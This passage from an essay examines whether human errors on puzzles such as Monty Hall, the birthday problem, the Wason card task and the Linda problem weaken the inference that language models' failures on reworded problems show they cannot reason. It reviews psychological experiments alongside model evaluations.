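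Early language models made the same mistake. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) reports that a version of GPT-3 made it on 72% of such questions. When a model accepted a false detail, such as the wrong location for the Sagrada Família, the researchers reset it and asked about that detail separately, to check that it could give the correct one. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this mistake with the surgeon riddle, where a model also seems to connect the question too quickly with a learned answer.

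The comparison fits the cause of the error well. In both cases the solver has the relevant knowledge but answers a familiar question that closely resembles the one asked. The comparison is also a good example for the parity argument, since nobody denies that the people who say "two" can reason.

The comparison works less well for what the solver misses. "Moses" is one wrong name in a question about numbers, a detail many listeners would politely ignore, and "two" is the right answer to the question the speaker almost certainly meant to ask. The statement that the car is always behind door 1 is a full sentence that settles the answer, so someone who overlooks it has missed the point of the question. The surgeon riddle with the dead mother falls in between, since it changes only a word or two, but those words decide the answer.

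A fairer human comparison would test people who know a puzzle's familiar answer on an altered version where that answer is wrong.

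## Human errors on Monty Hall and the birthday problem

The parity argument relies on comparing models' errors with human errors, and the Monty Hall and birthday problems provide famous examples of the latter. People make these errors on the original, unaltered puzzles.

### Two hosts who look the same

In the standard Monty Hall problem, the two-in-three chance of winning by switching depends on a few assumptions. The car is equally likely to be behind each of the three doors. The host always opens one of the two doors you didn't pick to show a goat, choosing at random if both hide goats, and he always lets you switch.

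If you play 300 games and pick door 1 each time, the car should be behind each door in about 100 of them. The table shows the number of games in which the host opens door 3 and reveals a goat, first for the standard host and then for one who doesn't know where the car is and opens door 2 or 3 at random.

| Car is behind | Games | Standard host shows a goat behind door 3 | Random host shows a goat behind door 3 |
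|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Door 2 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Door 3 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

With the standard host, you see a goat behind door 3 in 150 games, and the car is behind door 2 in 100 of those. Switching therefore wins with a probability of 2/3. The host has to open door 3 whenever the car is behind door 2, but opens it only half the time when the car is behind your own door, so the open door is evidence for door 2. Wilcox (2024), in *Likelihood neglect bias and the mental simulations approach*, gets the same figure from Bayes' theorem:

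(1 × 1/3) ÷ (1/2 × 1/3 + 1 × 1/3 + 0 × 1/3) = 2/3

The random host sometimes opens door 3 and reveals the car, and those games don't count because you saw a goat. In the 100 games that remain, the car is behind door 2 only 50 times, so switching wins half the time. You see the same thing in both games, and only the host's rule is different.

The answer changes if the host follows a different rule. If he opens a door only when you have picked the car, switching always loses. If he usually avoids door 3 when he has a choice, opening it in only 10 of the 100 games in which the car is behind your door, switching wins 10 times in 11 when he does open door 3.

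### Letters and experiments

The puzzle became famous in September 1990, when Marilyn vos Savant answered a reader's question about it in her *Parade* magazine column and advised switching. About 10,000 readers wrote in, nearly 1,000 of them with PhDs, and most told her she was wrong. Watzek, Whitham and colleagues (2018) report in *Responses to Modified Monty Hall Dilemmas in Capuchin Monkeys, Rhesus Macaques* that 92% of the angry letter-writers rejected her answer.

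Letters are a poor guide to how common the error is, since readers who agreed with her had little reason to write. The published question also said only that the host knew what was behind the doors, not that he had to open one with a goat and offer a switch. A reader who assumed the host made the offer mainly to contestants who had already picked the car had a fair reason to keep the first door.

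Experiments have found the same preference for staying. Granberg and Brown reported in 1995 that only 13% of 228 people switched. Watzek and colleagues reported that an average of 85.5% stayed across 13 studies of standard versions. Granberg's *Cross-cultural comparison of responses to the Monty Hall Dilemma* (1999) found no significant difference between students in Brazil, China, Sweden and the United States. *Why Humans Fail in Solving the Monty Hall Dilemma* (2018), a review of 26 articles by Saenen, Heyvaert and colleagues, reports that between 79% and 87% of people in this cross-cultural research stuck with their first door.

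### Why people stay

Most people think the two closed doors are equally likely to hide the car. In one experiment, 86% of participants chose "the chances are equal" when it was offered as an answer alongside staying and switching. *Reasoning in the Monty Hall problem* (2003) varied the numbers of prizes and doors, and found that people seem to divide the number of prizes by the number of doors still closed, which gives 1/2 for one car and two doors.

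To check whether misunderstanding the host explained these errors, Wilcox first asked people which door he would open if the car was behind door A, and which if it was behind door B. The results included only people who answered correctly and didn't already know the puzzle. Of 50 such people who received no training, 42 also had the numbers they needed, knowing that the host had a 50% chance of opening door C in the first case and a 100% chance in the second. Yet 40 of them didn't see that these numbers mattered and still thought the two closed doors equally likely to hide the car. None of the 50 gave the right probabilities.

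That result doesn't rule out misunderstanding as a cause of error in other people. Of the 196 who finished Wilcox's survey, 94 failed the checks or already knew the puzzle, so the result mostly applies to careful readers. But those readers still got the answer wrong, even though careful readers are the people most likely to get it right.

A belief in equal chances can't be the whole explanation, because it gives no reason to prefer staying. Another cause is regret, since people expect to feel worse if they switch away from the car than if they fail to switch to it. In an experiment that Saenen and colleagues describe, people switched more often when a computer had made the first choice for them, which left them with less to regret.

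Watzek and colleagues also asked students to explain their choices. About 28% of both those who stayed and those who switched said the chances were equal. Stayers mentioned intuition more often than switchers did (38.5% versus 9.4%). So some people who switch have made the same mistake about the probabilities as some who stay, and happened to choose the better door. The percentage who switch is therefore only a rough measure of how many understand the puzzle.

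### Practice, and the pigeons

People switch more often if they play repeatedly and see the results. In Granberg and Brown's study, the switching rate rose from 12% to 55% over 50 games, though the best strategy is to switch every time.

Herbranson and Schroeder's 2010 study, *Are Birds Smarter Than Mathematicians?*, tested six pigeons on the Monty Hall game. A bird pecked one of three lit keys, one of the other keys went dark, and the bird then pecked one of the remaining two, getting grain if it chose the right one. The pigeons switched in 36% of games on the first day and 96% on the thirtieth.

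Six students played a version of the Monty Hall problem on a touch screen, without doors, goats or a story. They switched in 57% of the first 50 games and 66% of the last 50. The later rate is close to the two thirds of games that switching wins, a pattern psychologists call probability matching. Someone who switches at random in two thirds of games will win only about 56% of all games (2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3), compared with 67% for someone who always switches.

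When the experimenters changed the rules so that staying won two thirds of the time, six other pigeons learned to stay, switching in only 4% of games by day 15. Six other students still switched in 28% of their last 50 games. The pigeons had evidently learned which choice won more often rather than a fixed preference for switching.

The birds had far more practice than the students, though the study is often told as a story about birds outwitting people. The birds built up to 100 games a day and continued for 30 days, while each student played 200 games in all. Six students is also a very small group. Watzek and colleagues later had 100 students play a similar game for up to 500 rounds, with no instructions beyond how to move the cursor and what the sounds meant. These students learned to switch nearly every time, and did so sooner than the 24 capuchin monkeys and seven rhesus macaques that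 played the same game.

The same students then read the ordinary puzzle on paper. Only about one in five of those who didn't already know it chose to switch, whether they had just played hundreds of rounds of the game or done an unrelated task. Those who had played the game had learned a winning habit but didn't apply it to the written version of the same problem.

Other experiments have found some carry-over from practice. In *Reasoning in the Monty Hall problem*, practice with a card game led people to switch in the written puzzle but didn't improve their grasp of the probabilities. Tubau, Aguilar-Lleyda and Johnson (2015), in *Reasoning and choice in the Monty Hall Dilemma (MHD)*, similarly conclude that practice in general makes people more sensitive to which choice wins more often without helping them reason correctly about why.

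### Explanations that help

Krauss and Wang tried to make the written puzzle easier in *The psychology of the Monty Hall problem* (2003). They asked people to take the host's point of view, consider each arrangement of the car and goats, and count those in which switching would win. They also did not say which door the host had opened. According to Kemmann (2024), in *Replication of Study 1 by Krauss & Wang*, 38% of the 34 people who read this version gave a correct justification for switching, compared with 3% of the 67 who read an ordinary one.

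Participants did much worse in a 2018 online replication. Only 19 people passed its checks, 11 of whom had read the helpful version, and none of the 19 gave a correct justification. If the true rate for the helpful version were 38%, the chance of 11 failures out of 11 would be about one in 200, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. The setting may be a better one, since the original participants worked on paper and could draw the doors, while the online participants had only a text box. Kemmann suggests that the puzzle may be very hard to solve without somewhere to sketch the possibilities.

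Wilcox taught people to imagine 30 games, place the car behind each door in ten of them, remove the games in which the host would have opened a different door, and count those left. They practised on a related puzzle about prisoners before seeing the Monty Hall problem. Afterwards, 16 of 50 gave the right probabilities, compared with none in the untrained group, and 52% said they would switch, up from 8%. The improvement is large, but about two thirds of the trained group still got the probabilities wrong. Three of the 16 who succeeded said they hadn't used the method, so they may have looked the answer up.

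In Krauss and Wang's training experiment, learning to count cases or picture the arrangements helped people with related problems, but learning Bayes' rule did not. *Convincing people of the Monty Hall Dilemma answer* reports that a guided diagram or a run of simulated games convinced people more than just being told the answer.

### More doors, boxers and an empty box

Vos Savant tried to persuade her readers by imagining a million doors, but 100 are enough. If the host opens 98 doors that hide goats, your first choice still has only a 1% chance of being right, so switching wins 99 times in 100. People switch more often when there are more doors, according to the studies that Saenen and colleagues reviewed, but most still say that each of the last two doors has a 50% chance. The extra doors make people doubt their first pick enough to switch, but don't change how they calculate the odds.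 On Watzek and colleagues' written puzzle, however, eight doors produced no clear improvement over three.

Changing the story can also help. In one version, you bet on one of three boxers, the other two fight, and you may then move your bet to the winner. If one boxer is certain to beat both of the others, this has the same structure as the door problem. More people switched in this version, probably because a boxer's win is more obviously informative than a door staying closed.

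People still make the mistake in some versions of the problem. *The Equiprobability Bias from a Mathematical and Psychological Perspective* describes three prisoners, A, B and C, one of whom will go free while the other two are executed. C persuades the jailer to name another man who will be executed, and the jailer names B. C thinks his chance of going free has risen from 1/3 to 1/2, and people tend to agree with him. His chance is still 1/3, and A's has risen to 2/3.

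Saenen and colleagues describe an experiment in which 108 students played a computer version of the Monty Hall problem. The computer showed boxes, one of which held money, and eliminated losing boxes after the student's first choice. Students switched most often when an eliminated box stayed on the screen labelled "empty", and least often when it vanished, though the odds were the same in both cases. So irrelevant changes do affect people's answers to this problem, at least when the problem is hard for them to begin with.

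If the host opens a door at random and happens to reveal a goat, the correct probability is 1/2, so someone who always says "fifty-fifty" gets this version right without noticing anything about the host. It would be a better test of people who have learned the standard solution, since they would have to recognise that it no longer applies. Herbranson and Schroeder tried a similar version with pigeons. The computer darkened one of the two unpecked keys at random, even if it was the winning key, so staying and switching each won a third of the time. The birds settled on no common strategy, which is reasonable in a game with no best move, but this doesn't show what people would do.

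### An answer learned too well

The closest evidence on whether people misapply the standard solution comes from Wilcox's second experiment, which used the host who avoids door 3. The experiment had four groups of 25 people. Two groups first read the original puzzle with a common explanation of it. For one group, the explanation was a count of the arrangements in which switching wins. For the other, it was that the two doors you didn't pick have a combined 2/3 chance of hiding the prize, which passes to the one that stays closed. The third group learned the method of imagining games, and the fourth had no lesson. All participants chose from a list of possible answers.

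| Lesson on the original puzzle | Gave the old answer, about 2/3 | Gave the new answer, about 91% |
|---|---|---|
| Counting arrangements | 17 | 1 |
| The 2/3 passes to the other door | 18 | 1 |
| Imagining games | 8 | 11 |
| None | 1 | 1 |

Of the people who had no lesson, 21 said 50%. The common explanations had replaced that wrong answer with another. Neither explanation depends on how the host chooses between two goats, so people who followed them had no reason to change their answer when the host's habits changed. Imagining games does depend on how the host chooses, and more of the people taught to do that got the new answer right.

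This looks like the familiar answers that models gave to altered puzzles, but the consequences are milder. Switching was still the right choice in Wilcox's version, so carrying over the old number would not have cost anyone the car. The instructions also told people that the explanation might help with a later version, which encouraged them to reuse it.

It is harder to say whether people who have learned to switch would also switch when they should stay. Saenen and colleagues describe an experiment in which 95 students answered both the standard puzzle and one with a mean host, who opens a door only if you have already picked the car. Students did better when they saw the two puzzles side by side than when they saw them one after the other, probably because the comparison drew their attention to the host's rule. But staying in the mean host's game is weak evidence of understanding, because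 most people stay anyway. Granberg found that students in all four countries tended to stay, whether or not they should have switched. A proper test would take people who reliably switch in the standard game and either give them the mean host's game or tell them outright that the car is behind the door they picked.

### Twenty-three people and 253 pairs

The birthday problem is to find how many people must be in a room before there is a better than even chance that at least two share a birthday. The answer is 23, assuming that all 365 days are equally likely and that people's birthdays are independent, which rules out twins.

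It is easiest to begin with the chance that nobody shares a birthday. The second person has to avoid one day, which has a probability of 364/365. The third has to avoid two days, and so on up to the twenty-third, who has to avoid 22:

(364/365) × (363/365) × … × (343/365) ≈ 0.493

The chance of at least one match is therefore 1 − 0.493, or 50.7%. It is 47.6% with 22 people and 97% with 50.

The number seems less strange if we count pairs instead of people. Each of the 23 people can be paired with 22 others, and halving the total to avoid counting each pair twice gives 23 × 22 ÷ 2 = 253 pairs. Each pair has a 1 in 365 chance of sharing a birthday. If the pairs were independent, the probability of at least one match would be 1 − (364/365)²⁵³, which is just over 50%. They aren't quite independent (if Ann matches Ben and Ben matches Cai, then Ann must match Cai), so the exact figure is slightly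 different.

An even chance that someone in the room shares *your* birthday takes 253 other people. Each person adds only one relevant pair, the one with you, and an even chance again needs about 253 comparisons. With 183 other people, about half of 365, the chance is only 39%, because many of them share birthdays with one another and so cover fewer than 183 days.

The usual explanation for guesses far above 23 is that people think about matches with their own birthday. This is plausible, since "two people share a birthday" and "someone shares your birthday" are easy to confuse, although a better-than-even chance takes 23 people for the first and 253 others for the second. But popular accounts of the puzzle tend to give this explanation without evidence about how people reached their guesses, and a high guess alone doesn't favor it over other explanations. Someone who guesses 183 has probably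 just halved the number of days in a year, and someone who guesses 100 may have no method.

Asking for a probability would help to separate these explanations. A person who is told that 23 people are in the room, and who considers only matches with one particular person, should put the chance of a shared birthday at about 6%. If she is then reminded of the other pairs, she should give a much higher figure. If the reminder makes no difference, she is making some other mistake.

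A small change could also show whether someone who knows the answer understands it. For example, the birthday problem can be changed to ask how many people are needed for a better than even chance that two were born in the same month, if all months are equally likely. The same method gives five, with a chance of 62%, but someone who has only memorised "23" would have no way to work this out.

### How well the data support the usual description

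People who compare these human errors with those of language models usually say that the errors occur on the original problem, that most people make them, that they follow from an identifiable false assumption, and that instruction can correct them. The evidence for these claims is much better for Monty Hall than for the birthday problem.

| Feature | Monty Hall | Birthday problem |
|---|---|---|
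| Occurs on the original problem | Well supported | Commonly reported, but assumed here |
| Most people make the error | Well supported, mainly among students | Assumed |
| Follows from an identifiable false assumption | Well supported for the probabilities, less so for the choice to stay | Plausible but assumed |
| Instruction can correct it | Supported for some people | Assumed |

People get the Monty Hall problem wrong because they assume that every closed door is equally likely to hide the prize, however the host came to leave it closed. The best evidence is Wilcox's untrained group, who knew the host's rules and still split the chances equally. This explanation is unusually specific for a human error, and it also predicts that people should do well by accident when the host opens a door at random.

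The claim that instruction can correct the error needs the most qualification. The lessons described above were short, and each left most people unable to give the right probabilities or justify them. Longer teaching might do better, but there is also some evidence from outside the laboratory. In Watzek and colleagues' study, 27 students said that they had met the puzzle before and knew the correct answer. On the written version, 19 of them switched and the other eight stayed with their first door.

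## Whether human errors defeat the inference

Most people get the Monty Hall problem wrong, and nobody concludes that most people cannot reason. Those who make the parity argument want models to have the same benefit of the doubt. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People fail in ways comparable to the ways models fail under trivial changes.
2. Those failures do not show that people cannot reason.
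3. The same standard must apply to people and to models.
4. So the models' failures do not show that models cannot reason.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but each premise needs some qualification.

### Who argues this way

Grzankowski and colleagues base a version of the argument on cognitive biases, the systematic errors that psychologists have catalogued since the 1970s. Psychologists infer from the Linda problem that people sometimes use a shortcut, not that they are unable to judge how probable it is that two things are both true. Similarly, after people study a list of words such as "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream", many remember seeing "sleep", which wasn't on the list. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this with models that state plausible falsehoods. In both cases the error suggests thinking by association, but it doesn't show that the system is capable of nothing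 else. They call these parallels suggestive and don't claim to settle the matter.

Scott Alexander's 2025 satire *What Is Man, That Thou Art Mindful Of Him?*, published on Astral Codex Ten, applies the sceptic's argument to humans. God and Iblis, the devil of Islamic tradition, debate on a podcast whether humans are intelligent. Iblis admits that humans can answer mathematical questions but denies that they understand mathematics. He cites one who can solve a problem he learned at school but not a new problem that needs the same function. God blames the human architecture, which can hold only about seven chunks of information without a scratchpad. Iblis also presents a human who can't see that a pound of bricks weighs the same as a pound of something else, and accuses him of pattern-matching on the word "bricks".

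The joke is also an argument. If this way of reasoning leads from true observations about people to a false conclusion, it is unsafe to use on models. Iblis replies that God can excuse each failure separately, but all of them together have only one plausible explanation. Evidence does accumulate like that, and God has no real answer, although Iblis went looking for his examples. Readers reject his conclusion because they already know from other evidence that people can reason, and they may not have such evidence about models.

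### Human failures after a change of wording

The Monty Hall and birthday problems give the first premise little support. People get these problems wrong in their original form, so their errors are like a model's failure on a hard problem. The robustness argument instead concerns a solver who succeeds on one problem and fails on another with the same structure.

Peter Wason's card task comes closer. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To find out whether the rule is true, you have to turn over the D and the 7. The 7 matters because a D behind it would break the rule. Most people choose the D, but many more choose the 3 than the 7, although nothing behind the 3 could break the rule.

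*Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* (Stich, 1985) describes a version of the Wason selection task with circles on half-masked cards, which only five of 128 university students solved. In another experiment, the cards were replaced by envelopes and the rule was that a sealed envelope must carry a fivepenny stamp. There, 22 of 24 people got it right.

The Linda problem is similarly sensitive to wording. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1983 study, 85% of students thought Linda more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. In Alexander's satire, God offers the common excuse that "bank teller" seems to mean one who isn't a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman tried to rule out that reading by changing the option to a bank teller "whether or not" she is active in the feminist movement. Even then, 57% made the error, so the excuse explains some of the failures but not most of them.

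Asking for counts helps more. In 1988, the psychologist Klaus Fiedler asked how many of 100 people who fit Linda's description were bank tellers, and how many were feminist bank tellers. Tversky and Kahneman had made a similar change to a question about a health survey, asking people to estimate how many men had suffered a heart attack, and how many were over 55 and had suffered one.

| Problem | Wording | People who avoided the error |
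|---|---|---|
| Card task | Circles on masked cards | 4% |
| Card task | Sealed envelopes and stamps | 92% |
| Linda (Fiedler) | Which is more probable? | 9% |
| Linda (Fiedler) | How many out of 100? | 78% |
| Health survey | What percentage of the men? | 35% |
| Health survey | How many of the 100 men? | 75% |

Gigerenzer (1991) criticised psychologists who treated such errors as basic shortcomings in statistical reasoning. In his view, people reason much better about counts than about the probability of a single event.

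Replacing "what percentage" with "how many of the 100" is about as slight as a change can be, and it doesn't alter the logic. The change from circles to stamps is larger, because people already know what breaking a familiar rule looks like. A critic may say this change isn't trivial for people because the circles are harder for them, but then a defender can say the same about models when experimenters replace meaningful words with random strings. Either way, people who do well on one wording can do very badly on another with the same structure.

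### The same items for people and models

It would be better to give people and models the same items. In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) did this with three kinds of new problem and five models, the latest being a version of GPT-3.5. They use "content effect" to mean the advantage a solver gets when a problem's subject matter supports the logically correct answer.

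The easiest task was to complete sentences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then…", where the logical ending contradicts common knowledge. People and models mostly got these right, and whether the ending was believable made no significant difference to their accuracy.

The second task was to judge whether arguments were valid. The argument "All students read. Some people who read are professors. Therefore some students are professors" is invalid, and people tend to notice. If "are professors" is replaced with "write essays" in both places, the argument is still invalid, but people often accept it because they believe the conclusion. People and all five models were more accurate when the argument was valid and its conclusion believable, or invalid and its conclusion unbelievable. An earlier study by Jonathan Evans and colleagues had also found this effect in people, who accepted invalid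 arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time.

The card task required choosing exactly two cards, so a random choice would be right one time in six. People as a whole did not do significantly better than chance. The slowest 15%, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance on realistic rules but not on arbitrary ones. The models generally did better than people, and they also did better on realistic rules than on arbitrary ones, although for two models the difference was only marginally significant.

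The models also resembled people on individual arguments. They tended to have difficulty with arguments that people often misjudged, and were less confident on those that people took longer over. But on the card task, people more often made the mistake of picking the two cards named in the rule, while the models more often picked an irrelevant card like the F.

These results support the first premise better than Monty Hall does, but similar errors can have different causes. Lampinen and colleagues suggest two explanations. Models and people may both come to rely on content because most of what they encounter is familiar and believable, so relying on it usually helps. Or the models may have copied human errors from their training text. If a student copies her neighbour's wrong answers, her teacher can't learn from them how she would have approached the problems herself.

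Newer models still show content effects on harder material. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) tested models on sentences with nested clauses. Some were plausible ("The cat that the dog chased meowed") and others were not ("The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail"). The models had to answer questions such as who seated the waiter. With one or two nested clauses, three non-reasoning models from early 2025 did about equally well on both kinds of sentence. With six, their average accuracy was more than nine percentage points higher on the plausible sentences. Reasoning models were more accurate, but in their chains of thought they still sometimes chose the plausible reading over the literal one.

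Madhusudan and colleagues also tested 24 volunteers. Plausibility helped them at some depths and hindered them at others. The researchers contrast this with the models' steadily widening gap, but the human results are weak evidence for a contrast. The study used one sentence of each kind at each depth, and three people read each sentence, so a single odd sentence could have reversed the result. The volunteers also saw no sentence with more than four nested clauses, while the models' gap was widest at six.

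In other comparisons, people did clearly better than models. Scrambled alphabets barely affected their scores on the simplest letter-string puzzles, and they looked for a trick in altered riddles far less often than models did. But on the altered false-belief stories, people also failed about half the alterations. The first premise is therefore true for only some kinds of change, and anyone defending the inference has to show that it holds for the kind in dispute. The evidence about how people handle new names in school problems is thin, because Mirzadeh and colleagues didn't test people.

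### Whether experiments can show that people are irrational

The second premise was the subject of a long dispute before anyone applied it to machines. The Oxford philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (2008), a reprint of an article from 1981, argued that no experiment could show that normal people lack the competence to reason correctly. As Stich reconstructs it, the argument has three steps:

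1. We justify rules of good reasoning by our intuitions about particular cases. The rules are the simplest set that captures most of those intuitions.
2. A psychological theory of people's competence at reasoning is the simplest set of principles that captures most of the same intuitions.
3. So the two theories are identical, and people's competence cannot fall short of the rules.

Cohen accepted that people make many mistakes, but he attributed them to performance rather than competence. A speaker who loses track of a long sentence still knows her own grammar. Similarly, Cohen argued, someone who chooses the wrong cards may have a faultless competence but fail to apply it because of inattention or poor memory.

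The Behavioral and Brain Sciences published Cohen's article in 1981 with nearly thirty commentaries, including replies by Kahneman, Tversky, Wason and Stich. In a later paper, Stich objects that people may differ in their reasoning competence, just as speakers of French and Korean differ in their grammar. If they do, Cohen's method produces several sets of rules, and calling each set right for the person who has it would excuse any stupid inference that someone is consistently inclined to make. Going by the majority would not solve the problem, because most people probably ignore regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones, and this is a mistake however many people make it. Stich prefers to judge inferences by the competence of experts in the relevant kind of reasoning.

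This objection seems to me to refute the claim that no experiment could reveal a defect in human reasoning. Even if Cohen were right, his argument would not help defend language models. It applies to people because their intuitions are the evidence for what counts as good reasoning. Nobody works out the rules of arithmetic from a model's inclinations, so nothing guarantees that a model's competence will match those rules.

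Kahneman and Tversky did not claim that people are incapable of reasoning. They distinguished errors of application, in which people know and accept a rule but fail to use it, from errors of comprehension, in which they don't recognise the rule as valid. Someone who judges Linda more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, but agrees at once when a friend points out that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, has made an error of application.

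Some errors on the card task look more like errors of comprehension. Wason and his colleague Philip Johnson-Laird worked with students who had said they needed to see only the card with a circle on the left. The researchers unmasked that card and the one with no circle on the right. Each mask hid a circle, so the second card broke the rule. Many students agreed that it did but still insisted that they had needed to see only the first, which a slip in attention doesn't explain. These students could follow a conversation about the cards and defend their choice, so they were plainly reasoning, but they seem to have lacked a general procedure for testing a rule of this form.

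Experiments can therefore show that people lack particular reasoning abilities, but they haven't shown that people don't reason at all. We can safely assume the second premise, that people reason, when it concerns reasoning in general, but not when it concerns one kind of problem.

### Perhaps people were not reasoning

Another defence of people is that they often answer such questions without reasoning. Kahneman places intuitive judgement between the automatic operations of perception and the deliberate operations of reasoning. If "feminist bank teller" is an intuitive response to Linda's description, the error is little evidence of what the same person would conclude after working the problem out.

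Experts have such intuitions too. In his 2002 Nobel Prize lecture, Kahneman recalled that his first article with Tversky examined the casual judgements of researchers with statistical training. These researchers paid very little attention to sample size, though they knew well why it matters. Kahneman and Tversky noticed the same gap between knowledge and intuition in themselves.

This explanation works well for quick answers, and it can also apply to a model that has to answer at once. It works less well for a reasoning model that has written out several pages of steps, and it doesn't cover all human errors either. Extra time went with better results on the card task, but only when the rules were realistic. In an earlier study that Lampinen and colleagues cite, fewer than half of mathematics undergraduates and academic mathematicians solved the version with an arbitrary rule, and it is hard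 to believe that so many mathematicians didn't stop to think.

The explanation also partly supports the sceptic. If people weren't reasoning when they failed with the circles, perhaps those who succeeded with the stamps weren't doing much reasoning either. They may have known from experience to watch for sealed letters without enough postage. Psychologists have taken this possibility seriously for decades, and some attribute success with familiar social rules to a mechanism specialised for them. This is the robustness argument applied to people, since researchers saw performance fall sharply after a change of content and came to doubt that a general procedure for such rules had produced the earlier successes.

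When the evidence supports it, we already conclude that a person didn't solve particular problems by a general procedure, and applying the same standard to models means concluding this about them too. If a model's accuracy collapses when the names change, it probably didn't solve the original problems that way, however people perform on card-based reasoning tasks.

### Equal standards and unequal evidence

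The third premise is hard to reject as it stands. Grzankowski and colleagues trace it to Alan Turing's view that we shouldn't assume a machine cannot think just because it is a machine. But we can apply the same standard to two systems and still reach different verdicts, because we may know more about one of them.

Suppose we put the odds that an adult has a general procedure for school arithmetic at 1,000 to 1, and the odds that a certain model has one at 4 to 1. If each fails the Priyanka problem, we divide both odds by the same likelihood ratio, 12. The adult's odds fall to about 83 to 1, a probability of 99%, while the model's fall to 1 to 3, or 25%, as in the earlier calculation. The starting odds are invented, but reasoning this way is not a double standard.

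There is plenty of independent evidence that people reason. Cohen opens his article by observing that the students who do so badly in psychologists' experiments go on to run the institutions of modern civilisation. He also mentions that people couldn't drive cars unless they judged uncertainties fairly well. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that we have much more evidence about another person, who acts as we do and has a body like ours, than about a language model, though they doubt that the body matters in principle.

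Stich disagrees with some philosophers' view that natural selection must have made us good reasoners. One of his examples is a toad that learns in a single trial not to eat a noxious millipede, but keeps swallowing air-gun pellets rolled past it until it is too full to jump. Its way of choosing food works well where it evolved and fails badly elsewhere. Many sceptics similarly expect models to do well on material like their training data and badly on anything else. The evidence for human competence comes from what people have done in many different settings, and a model's achievements can be evidence of its competence in the same way. Its contributions to research mathematics are substantial evidence because they are independent of how it handles trick questions.

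We also know less about how models fail. Millière and Rathkopf point out that psychologists interpret tests using many background assumptions about how people usually work, and that there is no prior reason to expect those assumptions to hold for models. An examiner who has watched a student prove a theorem can safely skip testing the student on multiplication tables, but she can't skip the easy questions with a model, because models that do well on competition problems have failed easy ones about Alice's friends.

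This ignorance makes both a model's successes and its failures harder to interpret, because it leaves the likelihood ratio uncertain. It is sensible to be less certain about whether the model can reason, rather than to conclude that it can't.

### Errors we can imagine making

Stich suggests that some errors seem much worse than others because, when we say what someone believes, we presuppose that she resembles us in relevant ways. We can easily describe the beliefs of a person who chose the wrong cards, because we can imagine choosing them ourselves. We doubt that she has the beliefs at all only when we can't imagine making her errors. If he is right, it isn't surprising that people take a model's advice to walk to the car wash as proof that the model isn't thinking, but see a wrong answer about Monty Hall as a human mistake.

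This would explain people's reactions but not justify them, because a strange error may come from an unfamiliar way of solving problems that works well in general. Millière and Rathkopf accuse people who overlook this of mechanistic chauvinism, and sum up the mistake as "all cognitive kinds are *human* cognitive kinds". Someone might reply that human cognition is the only reasonable yardstick, since it is the only undisputed case of thinking with language and models learn from human text. Millière and Rathkopf accept it as a starting point, but they borrow from the philosopher Ali Boyle the idea that human abilities can guide the search for similar ones in other systems without being conditions those systems must meet.

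The charge of mechanistic chauvinism doesn't apply to every critic. By their definition, a mechanistic chauvinist dismisses a model's method for being unlike ours even when the model does at least as well as people. When a model fails on items that people solve, the critic's complaint is that the method didn't work. A defender can answer this with evidence that an auxiliary factor caused the failure, but not by calling the critic a chauvinist.

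A mismatch between the tests given to people and to models is one such factor. In the comparison on nested grammar, people's advantage disappeared once Lampinen gave the models a few examples. Millière and Rathkopf compare this with research on animals, where psychologists try to make tests fair to each species. An animal that recognises itself in a mirror may still ignore a mark on its face because it doesn't care about the mark.

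Matching conditions completely for people and models is difficult. In Lampinen and colleagues' own card task, people clicked on one card at a time and could change their minds before continuing, while the models had to give both cards in a single answer with no chance to revise it. The models did better than people anyway, so this difference can't account for the result. If people had done slightly better, the result would have been hard to interpret.

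### Marcus on human error

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a critic of neural networks since the 1990s, thinks that human errors do not excuse those of machines. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, he discusses a 2025 paper from Apple that tested reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Claude succeeded in fewer than 80% of attempts with seven discs and almost none with eight.

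Marcus concedes that many people would also fail with eight discs, but replies that people invented computers and calculators because they make such mistakes. He wants artificial general intelligence to combine human adaptability with a machine's reliability, and he wouldn't entrust the world's infrastructure to a system that fails to carry the one, even though people sometimes make the same mistake.

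That is reasonable to want from a machine, but it concerns reliability more than reasoning, since a pocket calculator is reliable without reasoning. Someone can accept everything Marcus says about infrastructure and still believe that the model reasons, in the unreliable way that people do.

Two other points in his article do bear on reasoning. One is that people often fail for lack of memory, which he thinks can't excuse a model with gigabytes of it. But those gigabytes mostly hold what the model learned in training and don't keep track of the discs. Still, a model that writes out its moves can refer back to them, so lack of memory is less of an excuse for its failures than for those of someone solving the puzzle in her head.

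The other point comes from Iman Mirzadeh, who worked on the Apple paper and on GSM-Symbolic. Mirzadeh told Marcus that the researchers weren't claiming that people have no limits. They had also given the models the solution procedure, so that the models only had to follow the steps, and this didn't help. That result is better evidence about how the models work, because they didn't have to discover a method. To answer it by pointing to human errors, someone would have to give people the same instructions and see how far they got.

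A puzzle with seven discs takes at least 127 moves, and one with eight takes at least 255. A model that made random slips at a constant rate and solved 80% of the seven-disc puzzles should solve about 64% of those with eight (0.8^(255/127)). Claude's success rate fell to almost nothing, so occasional slips don't explain the drop. But the longer puzzle is also harder, and the result may not hold for other models. One reader commented that Gemini 2.5 Flash had solved the puzzle with eight discs, and another reported success with nine, though the first answer included code and neither reader gave a success rate.

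### A defence that works for guessers too

The parity argument shows that failing when the wording changes isn't enough to prove that a system cannot reason. People can reason, and they too fail after some wording changes as slight as those that cause models to fail.

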